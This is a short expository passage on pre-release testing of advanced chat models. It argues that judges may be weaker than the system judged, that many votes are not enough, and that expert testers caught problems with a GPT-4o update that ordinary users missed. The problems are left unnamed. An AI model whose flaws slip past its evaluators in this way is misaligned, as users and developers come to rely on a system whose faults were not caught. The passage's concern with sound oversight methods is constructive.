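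When a developer is deciding whether to release its best system, the available judges are least likely to be better at dialogue than the system they are judging. Collecting a large number of votes isn't enough to solve this. Before the GPT-4o update was released, a few expert testers were a better guide than the many users who tried it. A release test should therefore include people who talk to the system at length and can report problems that nobody thought to ask about.
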